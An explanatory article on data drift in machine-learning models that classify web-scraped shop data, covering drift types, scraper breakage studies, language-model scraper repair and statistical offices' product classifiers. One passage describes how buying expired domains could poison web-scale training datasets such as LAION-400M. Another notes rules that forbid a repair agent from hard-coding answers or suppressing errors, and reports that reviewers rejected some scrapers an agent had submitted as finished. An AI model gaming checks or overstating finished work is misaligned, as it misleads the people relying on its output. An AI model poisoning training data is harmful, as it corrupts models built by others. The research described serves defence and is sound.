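# Data drift in machine-learning models fed by scraped, changing sources, and how to detect it

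## How scraped data reaches a model and how it changes

A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rules from examples. During training, a computer adjusts the model until its output matches the known answers for a set of past cases. The people who run it then usually apply it unchanged to new cases, often for months. Data drift is any change, after training, in the data the model reads. The accuracy its makers measured holds only for data like their test data, so when the data change, the model still returns an answer for every case, but the answers can get worse without any error message.

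Models that depend on other people's websites are especially prone to drift. A scraper, or wrapper, is a program that extracts named fields, such as title and price, from web pages. Statistical offices use scrapers to measure inflation. *Text classification using machine learning methods* (2025) describes a project that collects about 50,000 price records a week from one country's main online shops. That was too many for staff to sort by hand, so the researchers trained models to do it, starting with 15 categories of food and household appliances.

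The running example is an invented catalogue of similar size. A company scrapes 10,000 shop offers a day, and a model sorts each one into a category such as jewellery, electronics or sports equipment. The model uses four fields: the title, the price, the brand and the shop's own category for the product. One offer is for a ring that measures its wearer's pulse. It has the title "Smart ring, black, size 9", the price 249.00 euros, the brand Velda (also invented) and the shop category "Rings".

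### From web page to prediction

To collect the ring's price, the scraper first sends a request to a web address. The shop's server answers with HTML, the marked-up text from which a browser builds a page. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, explains how to find a price in this text in its *Practical guidelines on web scraping for the HICP* (2020), written for its measure of inflation. An HTML page is a tree of nodes, and a programmer inspects that tree beforehand to find the node that holds the price. The programmer then writes a selector, often in a query language called XPath, which works like an address inside the tree. The scraper goes to that address, copies the text and stores it in a table with the date.

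Selectors depend on assumptions about page layout. *Web Price Extraction* (2026) reviews one system that looks for a number after the word "Price" or the abbreviation for the Vietnamese currency, and assumes that a product's name and price sit in neighbouring nodes. Rules like these work best on uniform sites with predictable markup and static content. A redesign that puts a discount badge between the name and price can break them.

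Eurostat distinguishes targeted scraping from bulk scraping. In targeted scraping, staff choose a list of products in advance, the scraper looks up each one, and staff replace any that disappear. In bulk scraping, the program goes through all of a shop's categories and collects whatever it finds. The invented company scrapes in bulk, so new products enter its table without anyone approving them.

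Staff build the training set by drawing a sample of past offers from the table and labelling each with the right category. Once training ends, the model's internal numbers stay fixed until someone retrains it on newer data. Every night, the model assigns a category to each of the day's 10,000 rows.

The company controls the selector, the table, the labels, the model and the date of the next retraining, but not what the shops sell, how they word a title or lay out a page, whether a server returns a fresh page or an old one, or whether the site still exists next month. Eurostat warns that sites change their layout often, shut down suddenly and sometimes block scrapers. In *Changing Data Sources in the Age of Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, De Boom and Reusens (2023) of Statistics Flanders regard this lack of control as the hardest part of using outside data, and one that people often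 ignore. They contrast it with surveys and administrative records, which statistics agencies have traditionally controlled.

### Four changes

Four things now happen to the catalogue, one at a time.

- (A) Shops start to sell "walking pads", flat treadmills that slide under a desk. No title in the training set contains the phrase.
- (B) One shop, the source of 2,000 of the 10,000 offers, starts to show its prices in cents. The ring that cost 249.00 now appears as 24900.
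- (C) The scraper keeps receiving old cached pages. Some server along the way returns a copy that it saved on 3 March, and the scraper stamps it with today's date.
- (D) The company revises its list of categories and moves smart rings from jewellery to electronics.

B is a format change, in which the source presents the same facts in another layout, field, type or unit. C is staleness, meaning the stored copy, or a model trained on it, reflects an earlier state of the source. The usual terms for A and D come from probability.

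### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let X stand for the four fields of an offer and Y for its right category. P(X) describes how often each combination of fields turns up. P(Y) gives the share of each category. P(Y|X) gives, for offers with a certain set of fields, the probability of each category. Two products of such terms both equal the joint distribution of fields and categories:

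P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the three classic kinds of drift as a change in one factor of the joint distribution, written as P(X)P(Y|X) or P(Y)P(X|Y). In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same, so each category still looks the same. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, so the right answer for the same input changes.

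Change A is covariate shift. A walking pad belongs with sports equipment today, and it would have belonged there last year had anyone sold one, so the best possible rule for sorting offers has not changed. But the model only approximates that rule, closely where training cases were plentiful and poorly where there were none, as with the new offers.

Covariate shift, in which P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not, is easy to misidentify. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) illustrates a harmful covariate shift with two bell curves, one for each class, centred at −1.5 and 1.5. Moving the second curve to 0.5 shifts the best dividing line from 0 to −0.5. A point at 0, where the two classes used to be equally likely, now more probably belongs to the second class. P(Y|X) has therefore changed, so the example doesn't meet the paper's own definition.

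None of the four changes is a clean case of label shift, though A comes close if the new products all fall into one category. Suppose instead that before Christmas electronics grows from 10% of offers to 40%, while jewellery stays at 20%. Suppose also that 2% of jewellery offers (rings) and 1% of electronics offers (fitness trackers) have the bare title "Band, black", and that no other category uses it. In October, jewellery with this title makes up 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004 of all offers and electronics 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, so a "Band, black" is jewellery with probability 80%. In December the electronics figure rises to 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.004, and the probability falls to 50%. No product has changed category, but P(Y|X) has changed, as it generally does under label shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating class shares, includes this change in its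 table of shifts. A measured change in P(Y|X) therefore does not by itself establish that categories have changed their meaning.

In change D, the right answer for the same title, price, brand and shop category was "jewellery" on Monday and is "electronics" on Tuesday. P(X) has not changed, so no check of the incoming offers alone can detect this. If the shop had instead moved the rings in its own menu and the company's list had stayed the same, an input field would have changed but the right answer would not.

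Changes like D do happen in the classification of scraped products. From January 2026, the EU's inflation measure follows a new product classification. Eurostat's *Questions & Answers on the improvements in the Harmonised Index of Consumer Prices* (2025) gives the reasons: some categories had become obsolete, new services such as subscriptions were hard to place, and the boundaries between some categories had blurred, as with smart watches. A classifier trained on the old codes makes errors wherever the boundaries moved. This sort of concept drift has a known start date and comes with a table that links old codes to new ones.

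Amos Storkey classified the types of dataset shift in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), the first book on the subject. Three years later, Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that published definitions of covariate shift contradicted each other, with most requiring P(Y|X) to stay fixed and one requiring it to change. They proposed using "covariate shift" only when the inputs cause the class, and "prior probability shift", their name for label shift, only when the class causes the inputs. For problems where the inputs cause the class, they used "concept shift" only when P(X) stays fixed. Shop offers don't fit neatly into either type of problem. A product has "treadmill" in its title because it is a treadmill, but the person who labels the offer picks its category from the title.

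Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which P(X) and P(Y|X) change together, which they considered rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) allows for them. It calls any change in P(X) covariate drift and adds the word "pure" when P(Y|X) stays the same, so one event can count as several kinds of drift. This looser scheme is more practical for a catalogue. If a new category list takes effect in January while shops are clearing their winter stock, P(X) and P(Y|X) both change in the same week.

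### Faults in the copy

B and C fit none of these definitions well, because the definitions leave out the scraper. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) provides a place for it by distinguishing the true features, X, from the recorded ones, X*. The world produces X and Y together, and the data pipeline then produces X* from X through a process written P(X*|X). Either process can change without the other.

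In change B, the ring still costs 249 euros and is still a ring. P(X, Y) is the same, and only P(X*|X) has changed. But nobody at the company observes X, the true price. Before the change, a recorded price of 2,499 meant a laptop or a television. Now it may also mean a phone case that costs 24.99 euros. Anyone who compares recorded prices with the correct categories will conclude that the relationship between price and category has changed. This looks just like concept drift, although P(Y|X) is stable.

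In change C, by contrast, the shop keeps replacing products at its usual pace, but X* now copies the state of 3 March instead of today's. If the shop replaces 1% of its offers a day, about 26% of the offers in the stored copy no longer exist after 30 days (1 − 0.99³⁰). Even if the model sorts every row correctly, its output gives a wrong picture of the current shop. Comparing the rows with earlier batches doesn't reveal the problem, because they look as they always did.

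Leest and colleagues show how mistaking one source of change for the other can distort estimates of a model's accuracy. They trained a model on a public dataset from a music-streaming service to predict which subscribers would leave. Then they simulated two events that lower recorded activity: a real drop in use, and a failed table join that filled in zeros for a random half of the users. They used two standard methods to estimate the model's current F1-score, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1, without new data on who actually left. Importance weighting, which gives more weight to old cases that resemble today's, was off by 0.01 after the real drop and by 0.16 after the failed join. Optimal transport, which pairs each new case with an old one and carries over the old answer, was off by 0.41 after the real drop and by 0.05 after the failed join. Assuming that nothing had changed gave errors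 of 0.12 and 0.09, respectively. When both events happened together, both methods did worse than assuming no change. The test used one dataset and simulated events, but the reason for the errors is general, because each method relies on an assumption about where the change came from.

The remedy also depends on what caused the change, since a change in the population may require retraining the model, while a fault in the pipeline has to be repaired.

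| Change | In the world | In the stored copy | Kind | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, walking pads | New products | Faithful | Covariate shift | Label some of the new offers, then retrain |
| B, prices in cents | Nothing | Wrong unit for one shop | Format change | Convert the prices, including those already stored |
| C, cached pages | Ordinary turnover | Stuck at 3 March | Staleness | Fetch fresh pages, discard the false ones |
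| D, smart rings | New category list | Faithful | Concept drift | Relabel old smart rings, then retrain |

### Live inputs and the next training set

Drift affects the frozen model first. In its developer guidance, Google calls a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it later receives "training-serving skew". One type is schema skew, in which the live data change format but training continues on data in the old format. Change B starts this way. The training set has prices in euros, but the live rows from one shop have them in cents, so the model misjudges that shop's offers.

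If nobody notices, the rows in cents enter the next training set. A price of 2,499 now occurs with both laptops and phone cases, so the new model learns to rely less on price for every shop. The test rows contain the same mixture, so the test score can look acceptable. When the shop goes back to euros or an engineer corrects the scraper, the retrained model faces drift again, this time because the fault is gone. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) warn in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that errors in input data can cancel out gains in speed and accuracy, both in training and in later use.

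Change C contaminates training data in a way that is harder to notice. Each day's table repeats the 3 March offers under a new date, so a training set made of "the last 60 days" contains many copies of those offers and little new data. A model retrained on it has a recent date but has learned mostly from old offers.

Adding the new offers to the training set fixes A, provided that people label them. If the company uses the model's own predictions as labels, it trains the model on its mistakes about walking pads. Retraining doesn't fix D until someone corrects the old labels. If the training set holds 900 smart rings that people labelled as jewellery last year and 100 that they have since labelled as electronics, a model fitted to all of them will keep classifying smart rings as jewellery, because the inputs look alike and the old labels outnumber the new.

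### Why outside sources change

De Boom and Reusens list seven causes of change in outside sources. The simplest is a change in data types or schemas, as when whole numbers become decimals or a column appears or disappears. Another is a change in collection technology, such as Twitter's programming interface (API). Twitter launched a new version in 2021 but kept the old one running, so many users delayed switching. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it suspended the existing API offerings. From 2023, any reasonably effective use cost more than $40,000 a month, and many researchers abandoned their projects.

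De Boom and Reusens call a third cause concept drift. They use the term for any change in the data distribution between training and use, so it is closer to data drift in general. They advise assuming that any derived field can be a prediction, because a field that looks like a plain fact may be the output of somebody else's model. In the invented catalogue, if the shop assigns categories with a model and then updates that model, the "shop category" field shifts for thousands of products overnight, and no page looks any different.

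Their fourth cause is a change in how often data arrives, including interruptions. If a source starts sending data every minute instead of every second, the distribution of the data will differ from the one the model trained on. The remaining three causes are not technical. A source's owner may sell it or close it. New privacy laws, contracts or access costs may restrict its use. Public opinion may turn against collecting certain variables, so that statisticians have to drop them and refresh the model.

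Besides lowering accuracy, changed data can bias statistics that ought to be neutral, and an outage leaves gaps. When one model's output feeds another, a disturbance in the first becomes a changed source for the second. Staff also spend unplanned time on these problems. When an agency has to replace a source, the new one almost never matches the old, and De Boom and Reusens ask it to mark the break openly, for instance on the published graph. Sometimes the agency has to discontinue the statistic.

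They recommend five precautions: a risk analysis before adopting a source, monitoring of data and models, several sources instead of one, sturdy engineering that includes data validation (automatic checks of incoming data against rules), and formal agreements with the provider. They rate the agreements highest. That advice is hard for scrapers to follow, since a company with a data contract would hardly need to scrape. Eurostat similarly calls scraping a last resort for when a shop will not give access to its database or till records. Even then, it suggests contacting the owners, who may announce large changes in advance. Using several sources is easier for scrapers. If another shop still sells the same ring for 249, a price of 24900 stands out.

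De Boom and Reusens concede that their precautions may leave readers unsatisfied. Their practitioners' checklist is useful for identifying what could go wrong with a source, but it has no figures on how often each cause occurs. Getting those figures requires observing real websites over a long period.

### Why a silent change is worse than a crash

Some changes cause a visible error. If the shop had started to write "249 euros", the import into a numeric price column would have failed, and an engineer would have found the error message the next morning. De Boom and Reusens call these the fortunate cases. But 24900 is a valid number, so it enters the table, the model returns a category, and the day's run ends normally.

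*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people who build or run such systems, at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industry and e-commerce. Data faults were the dominant kind of failure in six of the seven sessions. One team realised only after some months that a filter in its own pipeline had been discarding a quarter of its data. A participant in the same session admitted that the team relied on colleagues noticing odd output for its monitoring. Another team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting in the import of source data. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, online communities and their own contacts, so these accounts illustrate how faults stay hidden but cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

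Comparing predictions with the right answers can reveal a silent fault, but those answers are usually missing. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review that lists 19 obstacles to monitoring, notes that right answers may arrive late or never, or disappear because someone acted on the prediction. At the invented company, nobody labels yesterday's 10,000 offers unless the company pays for the labeling.

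The delay before a fault is noticed also affects how much of the damage can be undone. A crash at six in the morning loses one day of data, and the missing date is visible in the table. If change B begins in March and is noticed 60 days later, 120,000 rows carry a wrong price, but an engineer who can establish the first bad day can correct them by dividing by 100. If change C goes unnoticed for the same 60 days, the shop's real offers from that period can't be recovered from the table because they were never in it. Eurostat cautions that it is often impossible to go back and collect lost data.

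## Studies that watched websites change and scrapers fail

### How a path finds a field and loses it

To read the smart ring's price, a scraper follows an address through the page's tree of elements. Suppose the shop's page has one block (`div`) for the menu and a second for the product, which contains the text "249.00". An XPath address for the price could be `/html/body/div[2]/span[1]`. This address identifies the price only by its position, as the first short text element (`span`) in the second block of the page's body.

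Two small redesigns break the scraper in different ways. If a developer puts both blocks inside a new outer block, the old address matches nothing and the scraper returns an empty field. If the ring goes on sale and the new layout shows the former price, 299.00, crossed out before the current one, the address leads to the former price. The scraper then returns 299.00, which is a valid number in the usual format.

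An address can also start from a recognisable feature of the page. `//span[@class="price"]` finds every text element that the shop's developers have labelled "price", so it survives the new outer block. It fails when they rename the label, and it returns two values when the page also shows a former price with the same label. In *Web Data Extraction, Applications and Techniques*, Ferrara, De Meo and colleagues (2012) consider this inflexibility the major weakness of XPath, since even minor changes to a page can break an address written for an earlier version. They describe research on finding, among all the addresses that extract the same data, the one least likely to break when the page changes.

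Labels in a page's code can change very fast. *Web Price Extraction* describes Ringer, a browser extension that records a user's actions on a site and replays them later. In 60 seconds, one page's own code changed 1,499 element identifiers and 2,419 class labels without a reload. Ringer therefore compares more than a hundred features of each element, such as its text, size and position, and picks the closest match. Of 24 recorded scripts that worked at first, 20 succeeded at least once on every test date over three weeks, and two failed permanently.

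Scrapers are likely to extract wrong values from price pages because the pages contain so many numbers. One scraper in the same review collects every fragment of a page that could contain a price, then discards text that the page's code marks as struck through, fragments with the word "Save", and any group of three or more fragments that begin with the same characters. Its average precision across 735 sites was 81%, and it was perfect on 577 of them. Accuracy can also vary widely between sites. An older system, built on XPath, processed 743 of 792 product pages correctly on one Vietnamese shop but only 416 of 711 on another, which the review attributes to different page templates for different product categories. A redesign of one department's template could likewise make the scraped prices of treadmills wrong without affecting those of rings.

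In *Automatic Wrapper Adaptation by Tree Edit Distance Matching*, Ferrara and Baumgartner (2011) say that a scraper that keeps running but collects incorrect data is usually worse than one that stops, because the errors make the whole dataset inconsistent. They also say that minor page changes are much more common than full redesigns.

### Twenty-seven scrapers over ten months

Lerman, Minton and Knoblock (2003), in *Wrapper Maintenance*, monitored 27 scrapers from May 1999 to March 2000 to measure how often they broke. The scrapers covered 23 web sources, including Amazon, Barnes & Noble, telephone directories and stock-quote pages. Every 7 to 10 days the researchers sent each source the same 15 to 30 queries and stored the results. They compared each new batch with the last batch they knew to be correct, and checked all 438 comparisons by hand.

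The study found 37 changes in what the scrapers extracted. Seven came from edits to the scrapers themselves, such as making one return "$22.00" instead of "22.00". The other 30 came from changes to the websites, a little more than one per scraper in ten months.

The researchers also wanted to detect these changes automatically. Their method relies on the format of the extracted data. Prices, street addresses and telephone numbers each have a typical format, which usually stays the same when the page around them changes. If the format suddenly changes, the scraper is probably reading something else.

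Their learning program, DataProg, starts from values known to be correct. It splits each value into tokens (words, numbers and punctuation marks) and gives each token several types, from general to specific. The token "249" is a number, a three-digit number and a medium-sized number, between 10 and 1,000. DataProg then looks for sequences of types that occur at the start of the values more often than expected by chance. In one of the paper's examples, five street addresses all begin with a number and two capitalised words, as in "512 Oak Street". The type "capitalised word" accounts for 18% of all the types assigned to the tokens. At that rate, chance alone would put a capitalised word in the third place of all five addresses only about twice in 10,000 tries, so DataProg keeps the pattern. It keeps a general pattern over a specific one only if the general one explains significantly more of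 the data.

Next comes the comparison. Besides the patterns, the program records seven numeric features, such as the average number of rows per page and the share of tokens that are punctuation. For each feature it compares the value in the new batch, t, with the value it expects from the old batch, e, and adds up the differences:

q = Σ (t − e)² / e

For a pattern, e is the share of old values that fit it, multiplied by the number of new values. If 90 of 100 stored prices from one shop fit the pattern "number, point, two digits", 45 of 50 new prices should fit too. When the shop switches to cents (change B), "249.00" becomes "24900" and none of the new prices fit, so this feature alone adds (0 − 45)² / 45 = 45 to q. The program then raises an alarm, because with one pattern and seven numeric features, q exceeds 24.3 by chance only once in a thousand comparisons, the significance level the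 researchers chose.

The same calculation shows that the method misses some changes. If the scraper picks up the crossed-out 299.00, the new prices still have a decimal point followed by two digits, so q stays almost the same. The cached pages in change C don't affect q either.

The program caught 35 of the 37 changes, a recall of 0.95, and raised 13 false alarms, a precision of 35/48 = 0.73. That is a total of 15 mistakes over ten months, though the paper's abstract gives 16 over "a year". An earlier version raised 40 false alarms on the same data, and much of the improvement came from dropping its preference for very specific patterns. With the numeric features alone, precision was higher on a subset of the data, at 0.92, but the program caught only 55% of the changes.

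About 3% of the comparisons in which nothing had broken produced a false alarm. At that rate, a company that checked 200 scrapers a day would have to look into six or seven false alarms daily.

Five of these false alarms came from web addresses containing random session keys, and five from long fields, such as cinema showtimes, for which the program had learned overly specific patterns. Another came from a reference site that had changed its units from "km2" to "sq km", which is a format change even though the scraper still worked. Stock prices caused another alarm because most had fallen on the day of the old batch and most had risen on the day of the new one, so plus signs replaced minus signs. A statistical comparison of extracted values cannot by itself distinguish a broken scraper from a real change in the world.

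The study's conditions were also favourable. The researchers sent the same queries each time, so a working scraper returned nearly the same rows. The invented company scrapes whole catalogues, whose rows differ from day to day because of product churn, the rate at which products enter and leave. Websites in 1999 were simple, while many of today's pages load their prices with a script after the page has arrived.

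### Rebuilding a broken scraper

Once the program has detected a break, the old data can help to repair it. Lerman and colleagues did this in five steps.

1. DataProg learns how the values in each field begin and end, using data from before the break.
2. A second program scans the new pages for every piece of text that fits, and drops pieces of an unusual length. Hundreds of candidates can remain on a single page.
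3. The program works out the page's template, meaning the sequences of at least three tokens that appear exactly once on every page, such as a heading. Candidates inside the template are not data, so it removes them.
4. It groups the remaining candidates by their place between the template's parts, by the tokens just before and after them, and by whether a visitor can see them.
5. It scores each group by how many values it shares with the old data. If no group shares any, it picks the group whose patterns look most similar. The winning group serves as a set of labelled examples, from which a rule-learning program writes new extraction rules.

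The researchers tested this method on ten sources that return one record per page. It identified fields correctly 277 times and made 61 mistakes. The rebuilt scrapers had an average precision of 0.90 and an average recall of 0.80. Only eight format changes occurred in these sources during the test period, so most of the tests used pages that had not changed. For the sources that did change, the new rules recovered nearly all prices at Amazon and all prices at Barnes & Noble, but no correct share prices at one stock-quote site.

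That failure is the important one for price data. On the quote site, the program sometimes mistook the day's opening or highest price for the current price, and on a weather site it mistook the day's high or low for the current temperature. These values have the right format and appear on the right page, so Lerman and colleagues concluded that such fields may need human help or further analysis of how the fields relate to each other.

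Ferrara and Baumgartner's tool relies on the structure of the page rather than the shape of the data. It stores a copy of the part of the page tree that the scraper reads. When the scraper's address for that part no longer finds anything, the tool compares the copy with the parts of the new page and picks the most similar one. A matching element counts for less when it has many siblings, so one missing row in a long list hardly affects the similarity score. The researchers tested the tool on 70 pages from seven real sites that had changed, including eBay, Facebook and the price-comparison site Kelkoo. The adapted scrapers had 99% precision and 97% recall.

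Two details qualify these figures. For Facebook, Kelkoo and the bookmarking site Delicious, the researchers had to lower the similarity threshold, in two cases to 40%, to match most of the results. Someone who didn't already know the right answers would have trouble choosing the right threshold. The repair also starts only when the address matches nothing, so it doesn't run if the address now leads to the crossed-out price.

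### Repair by language model

*Co-Scraper* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to write scrapers. The model reads three sample pages from a site and marks the parts that matter for the requested fields, and a program removes the rest. The model then looks for an address for each field that works on all three pages. It uses unique attributes and meaningful labels where possible, and otherwise relative paths and matching text. The output is an ordinary program that can run on thousands of similar pages without using the model again.

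The training data included no university pages. On test sites in the other categories, these scrapers got 90% of fields exactly right but only 71% of whole pages, because one wrong field makes the whole page wrong. If a page has four fields and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, all four are right on only 66% of pages. A classifier that reads title, price, brand and shop category needs all four to be right. The test pages were stored snapshots, so the figures do not reflect later changes to the sites.

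*LiveWeb-IE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares web pages from a dataset of the early 2010s with the same pages on the live web in November 2025. The comparison includes only pages on which the wanted value was still present and identical, 10 from each of 10 sites. Language models wrote scrapers for both versions. The average F1-score of three methods that read the page's code was about 15 points lower on the newer pages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and about 17 points lower with Qwen-2.5, an open model. A fourth method, which locates the value on a screenshot of the page before writing an address for it, scored about 8 points lower on the newer pages with either model.

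The test shows that today's pages are harder to scrape than those of the early 2010s, even when the answer is the same. It does not show how long an old scraper keeps working, because the models wrote a new one for each version. On the live pages, precision stayed above 92% for every method while recall fell sharply, so most errors were missing values, which are easier to notice than wrong ones.

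Fewer studies repair scrapers on live websites. In *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a test of 320 questions in Chinese whose answers keep changing, such as whether Beijing's National Centre for the Performing Arts has a show tomorrow. Each question comes with a small scraper that fetches the current answer during the test. They report that writing and maintaining one scraper takes about four hours by hand, but about three minutes of human time with a language model's help.

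During the evaluation, about 5% of these scrapers needed repair because a website had changed. This figure does not give a weekly breakage rate, because the scrapers were older than the main test, which ran for six days from 10 to 15 January 2026. One scraper had already run on 31 October 2025.

If a scraper crashes, returns nothing or gives an obviously invalid answer, a language-model agent receives its code to repair. The agent opens the live page, looks for renamed labels or moved blocks, and rewrites the code. Its instructions forbid changing the question or the output format, writing a fixed answer into the code, or adding commands that suppress errors. The agent then runs the new version and compares the result with a screenshot of the page.

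Zhou and colleagues report that this restored execution in every case, which means between 8 and 16 repairs, since the harder questions reuse the scrapers of the easier ones. A repaired scraper runs again, but it could still return the wrong field. When the benchmark was built, human reviewers rejected 3.7% of the scrapers that the agent had written and submitted as finished, which hints at how often such errors occur. The paper reports no similar human review of the repairs. A scraper that returned a plausible wrong answer would also never have gone to the repair agent.

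*Social-Annotate* (Najafi, Uluturk and Varol, 2026) describes a stricter check. Its browser extension attaches survey forms to social media posts so that people can label them where they appear. When a site changes its page, the forms silently disappear, and the researchers note that the resulting gaps are hard to detect afterwards. A language model reads the new page and proposes new addresses. The system tests these on a saved copy and sends any error back to the model for another attempt. It then opens the page in a real browser, fills in and submits a test form, and checks that the stored record has the right post identifier, time and engagement figures. An operator sees a list of the differences between the old and new settings and has to approve them.

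The researchers tested this on archived pages of X, formerly Twitter, from 2010, 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2026. The forms worked on all five, and the stored record was complete on all but the 2010 page, which had no standard timestamp for the scraper to read. Two archived Bluesky pages also passed. LinkedIn's page was too long for the model, and the researchers could not test Instagram from a saved copy because parts of its pages appear only after a click. The test covered few cases, and none involved repairing a running study, but the check covers the content of each field as well as whether the code runs.

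After the redesign, the ring's page shows a former price of 299.00, a current price of 249.00 and an instalment of 20.75 a month. A repaired scraper that wrongly returns 299.00 runs without error, passes a format test, and even agrees with a screenshot if the checker asks only whether the number appears on the page. Comparing its output with the last correct values, as in the fifth of Lerman and colleagues' steps, is a better test. If the shop changes few prices overnight, most of the 2,000 offers should show the same price before and after the repair. If hundreds of them jump on the same day, the scraper has probably moved to another field. Shops sometimes launch a redesign and a sale together, which can also change many prices at once, and then someone has to check a few product pages by hand.

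### Prices that change between visits

A scraper can read the right field and still store an outdated value because the shop changes the price after the visit, sometimes within moments. *Web Price Extraction* mentions product pages that grey out after a click while the new price loads from the server. A script that reads the page too early records the previous price.

The delay usually comes from the time between visits. Suppose the invented company can make only 2,000 page visits a day instead of 10,000, and that 2% of prices change each day at random. It then visits each page every five days, so the stored prices are between zero and four days old. On average, about 3.9% of them, or some 390 prices, are out of date. If the company knew in advance which 200 prices would change each day, 200 visits a day would keep the whole table correct.

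Google researchers applied this idea to shopping advertisements, which have to show the merchant's current price. In *Predictive Crawling for Commercial Web Content* (2019), Han, Brodowsky and colleagues trained a model on products' price histories to predict which prices would change, and used the predictions to decide which pages to visit. They report considerable savings in crawling for Google and in server load for the merchants. The model also performed well on data it had not seen.

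They describe three difficulties any such system has to solve. The crawler sees a price only when it visits, so if a price drops on Tuesday and returns to its old level on Thursday, a crawler that comes on Monday and Friday records no change. New products have no history to learn from. The third difficulty is a feedback loop: the model's predictions determine which pages the crawler visits, and those visits supply the model's next training data. A product predicted to be stable gets few visits, so if its price starts to move, the model will probably get little data showing the change. A crawler can limit this by making some of its visits to randomly chosen pages.

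### Closed sources, decoys and altered pages

Site owners also deliberately change what scrapers receive. Twitter, for example, repriced its API, which ended many research projects. Najafi and colleagues describe this as part of a wider trend in which Facebook and others also restricted access or began charging for it. They add that shared research datasets shrink over time, because they often contain only post identifiers. Each new user has to download the posts again, and by then some are gone. The deleted posts are unlikely to be random, so a model trained on the remainder learns from a different mix than the original researchers used.

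Blocking is the more common measure against scrapers. In *Web Price Extraction*, a Russian business directory began blocking one system in the fifth round of requests. Disguising the scraper as a series of ordinary visitors stopped the blocks but made each round take about 25% longer. A block is relatively easy to notice if the site returns an error code, but harder if it returns a normal page asking visitors to prove they are human, because a careless scraper stores the text of that page as data.

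Cloudflare, which protects and delivers a large share of the world's websites, introduced decoy pages called "AI Labyrinth" in March 2025. When its system detects a crawler that ignores a site's instructions not to crawl, it can lead the crawler into a chain of AI-generated pages that human visitors never see. Cloudflare uses decoys because, it explained, blocking a crawler alerts its operator, who then changes tactics. The decoys contain true statements about science, to avoid spreading false information, but they have nothing to do with the site. A price scraper would find no price on such a page and return an empty field, but a program that collects running text for training would have no obvious reason to reject it.

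A page can also change after it is listed in a dataset. Some large image datasets, such as LAION-400M, consist of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues pointed out that some of the listed domain names had since expired and were for sale, and that a buyer would control what later users downloaded from them. They calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, about 40,000, for $60. The dataset's makers had looked at the original images, but the list of addresses would not show that any had been replaced.

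Their remedy is for the makers to publish a short digital fingerprint of each file, so that users can discard any file that no longer matches. This check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as when a site recompresses its images. It suits files that should stay the same, but not data such as shop prices, which are supposed to change.

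## Models that sort scraped products at statistical offices

Even when a scraper delivers every field correctly, the model that reads them can go wrong because the products change. Companies seldom publish how well their product classifiers perform over time, but statistical offices publish more because they have to justify their inflation figures. Several scrape prices from shops' websites or collect them from tills, use a model to sort the products into consumer price index categories, and publish their labelling rules, the model's scores and sometimes the objections of outside experts.

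Some of these data and models are already in use. Statistics Canada's *The Integration of Web-Scraped Data into the Clothing and Footwear Component* (2020) covers the agency's move to scraped prices in that part of its index. *Machine Learning Classification of Product Categories in Scanner Data* (Williams and Whitford, 2024), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, presents a model that sorts a department store's till records, along with research on how to maintain the model. In the largest recent effort, *Project Spectrum* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, classified 34 million products from the European Central Bank's daily price data. The UK has published the most detail about scraped products.

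### Clothing in the UK

Clothing makes up about 5% of the UK's consumer price index basket. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has traditionally collected prices for about 20,000 garments a month by hand. The UK Statistics Authority's *Clothing Classification and Product Grouping* (2023), written by ONS researchers for a panel of outside experts, describes data scraped from 17 online retailers, covering more than 900,000 different products a month.

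Few of these products stay on sale for long. In *Modernising the measurement of clothing price indices using web scraped data*, Greenhough counted about 500,000 products a month, of which some 150,000, or 30%, left and were replaced. (ONS had already reported more than 900,000 products in 2020, so this count is not smaller simply because it is older.) That turnover is close to the invented shop's 1% a day. If every product had the same 30% chance of leaving each month, 34% of the garments on sale in the training month would remain after three months, 12% after six and 1% after a year. Six months after training, almost nine in ten of the garments the model sorts would have come on sale since it was trained.

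ONS decided that people could not check so many products. For groceries, a model can instead suggest the five most likely categories out of more than 600, and a person chooses among them.

High product turnover does not always cause harmful drift. A new pair of jeans is easy to sort because its title usually contains "jeans". A sports top is harder to sort if its title could equally describe an ordinary T-shirt, and a new season can bring many such tops at once.

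To train and test its models, ONS labelled just over 54,000 products, 1% of the data from six months spread over the year. More than 30 staff labelled them in a purpose-built application. A random sample would have contained many women's shirts and hardly any boys' gilets, so ONS sampled each age and gender group in proportion to its number of categories. Women's clothing had 22 of the 85 categories and got 26% of the sample. ONS then divided the sample evenly among the retailers and their own menu headings. This sampling gives the model more examples of rare garments, but a score on the sample does not measure the share of all scraped products that the model sorts correctly.

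ONS also tested twelve of its labellers by having them independently sort the same 313 products. On average, they matched the majority's choice in 88.8% of cases, and all twelve agreed on more than half of the products. For a "sporty hooded jacket", five chose sports jacket, five chose jacket and two chose hoodie. The 2023 paper gives the same 88.8% but attributes it to 30,000 products that staff labelled twice, so one account is probably mistaken.

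This much disagreement makes drift hard to measure with later labels. If ONS hires a new team or tightens its guidance on hooded jackets, the labels counted as correct for those garments change, and so does the model's score, even though the shops sell the same clothes. ONS planned to use the test results to refine its guidance.

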